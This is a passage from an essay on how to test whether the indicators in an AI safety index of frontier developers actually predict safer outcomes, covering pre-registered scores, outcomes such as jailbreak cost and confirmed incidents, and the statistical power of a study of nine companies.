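An index that lowers a company's grade each time it discloses an incident gives companies a reason to disclose less. A fairer index would not penalize disclosure itself, but would lower grades for incidents that someone else had to reveal. Serious harm should still count against a company no matter who reports it, because otherwise companies could escape responsibility by reporting the harm themselves.

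### How to find out whether an indicator works

The only evidence for these indicators so far is that they seem plausible, which was also true of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Testing whether they predict safer development requires recording them now and comparing them with developers' safety outcomes later.

Researchers would first score every company on a fixed day and publish the scores, so that nobody could adjust them afterwards. They would have to state which documents they had scored. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces, complains that Anthropic has a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on models used internally. Amodei defends the second document as necessary for flexibility. Scores based on the two documents could be quite different.

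The date of a score matters because scores change quickly. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Unless the score is fixed in advance, a researcher could pick whichever edition best fits later events.

The outcomes need fixing in advance too. The Future of Life Institute added two indicators to its Current Harms domain in summer 2026, on major incidents and military use. Both additions are sensible, but a company's harms grade may now differ from its winter one because the definition changed. For a validation study, suitable outcomes would be:

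- the cost of breaking the company's next major model, in tests by an outside team
- serious incidents that someone outside the company has confirmed, adjusted for how widely people use its models
- the share of those incidents that the company found first

The people who measure these should not see the earlier scores, which would avoid the problem of one panel grading both columns.

Each indicator should then have to predict better than simpler measures, such as the number of pledges a company has signed, the company's size, and its own previous result. The previous result will probably be the hardest to beat, since a model that was easy to jailbreak in July may well have a successor that is easy to jailbreak in January. If a detailed score for outside testing predicts no better than the difficulty of jailbreaking the company's last model, the score isn't worth compiling as a forecast,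 though it may still help explain why safeguards are weak.

Six indicators and three outcomes give 18 possible relationships to test. If none were real and each had a 1 in 20 chance of looking real, at least one would look real about 60 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸), assuming the tests are independent. The researchers should therefore name one main test beforehand. A good choice would be whether the terms of a company's outside testing predict how hard its next model is to break, because both vary a lot and outsiders can check both.

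We can learn very little from one round of data on nine companies. With so few, a rank correlation is statistically significant at the 5 percent level only if it reaches about 0.70 in either direction. An indicator with a true correlation of 0.5 would be well worth having, but a study of nine companies would have only about a one in four chance of detecting that correlation. Raising the chance to 80 percent would take about 30 companies, which is more than the number of frontier developers.

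Repeating the study every six months helps less than it seems to, because a company tends to resemble itself. A rough formula for the number of independent observations is

9 × rounds ÷ (1 + (rounds − 1) × similarity),

where similarity is the correlation between one round's results and another's for the same company. If it is 0.7, four rounds produce 36 observations but are worth only 36 ÷ 3.1, or about 12. Following changes within each company would use the data better. If xAI adopted serious outside testing and its next model became much harder to break while its rivals' models did not, that would be stronger evidence than another ranking in which Anthropic came first and Mistral last.

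Such a study could still expose a bad indicator. If one kept ranking the companies in nearly the reverse order of their results, researchers would have good reason to drop it long before they could prove that another worked. If they froze the first scores in January 2027 and allowed six months for each round, the fourth round would end in January 2029. They would also need to keep following companies that fall behind. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the Future of Life Institute chose its companies in April 2026, and the institute kept it in the index for only one more edition.
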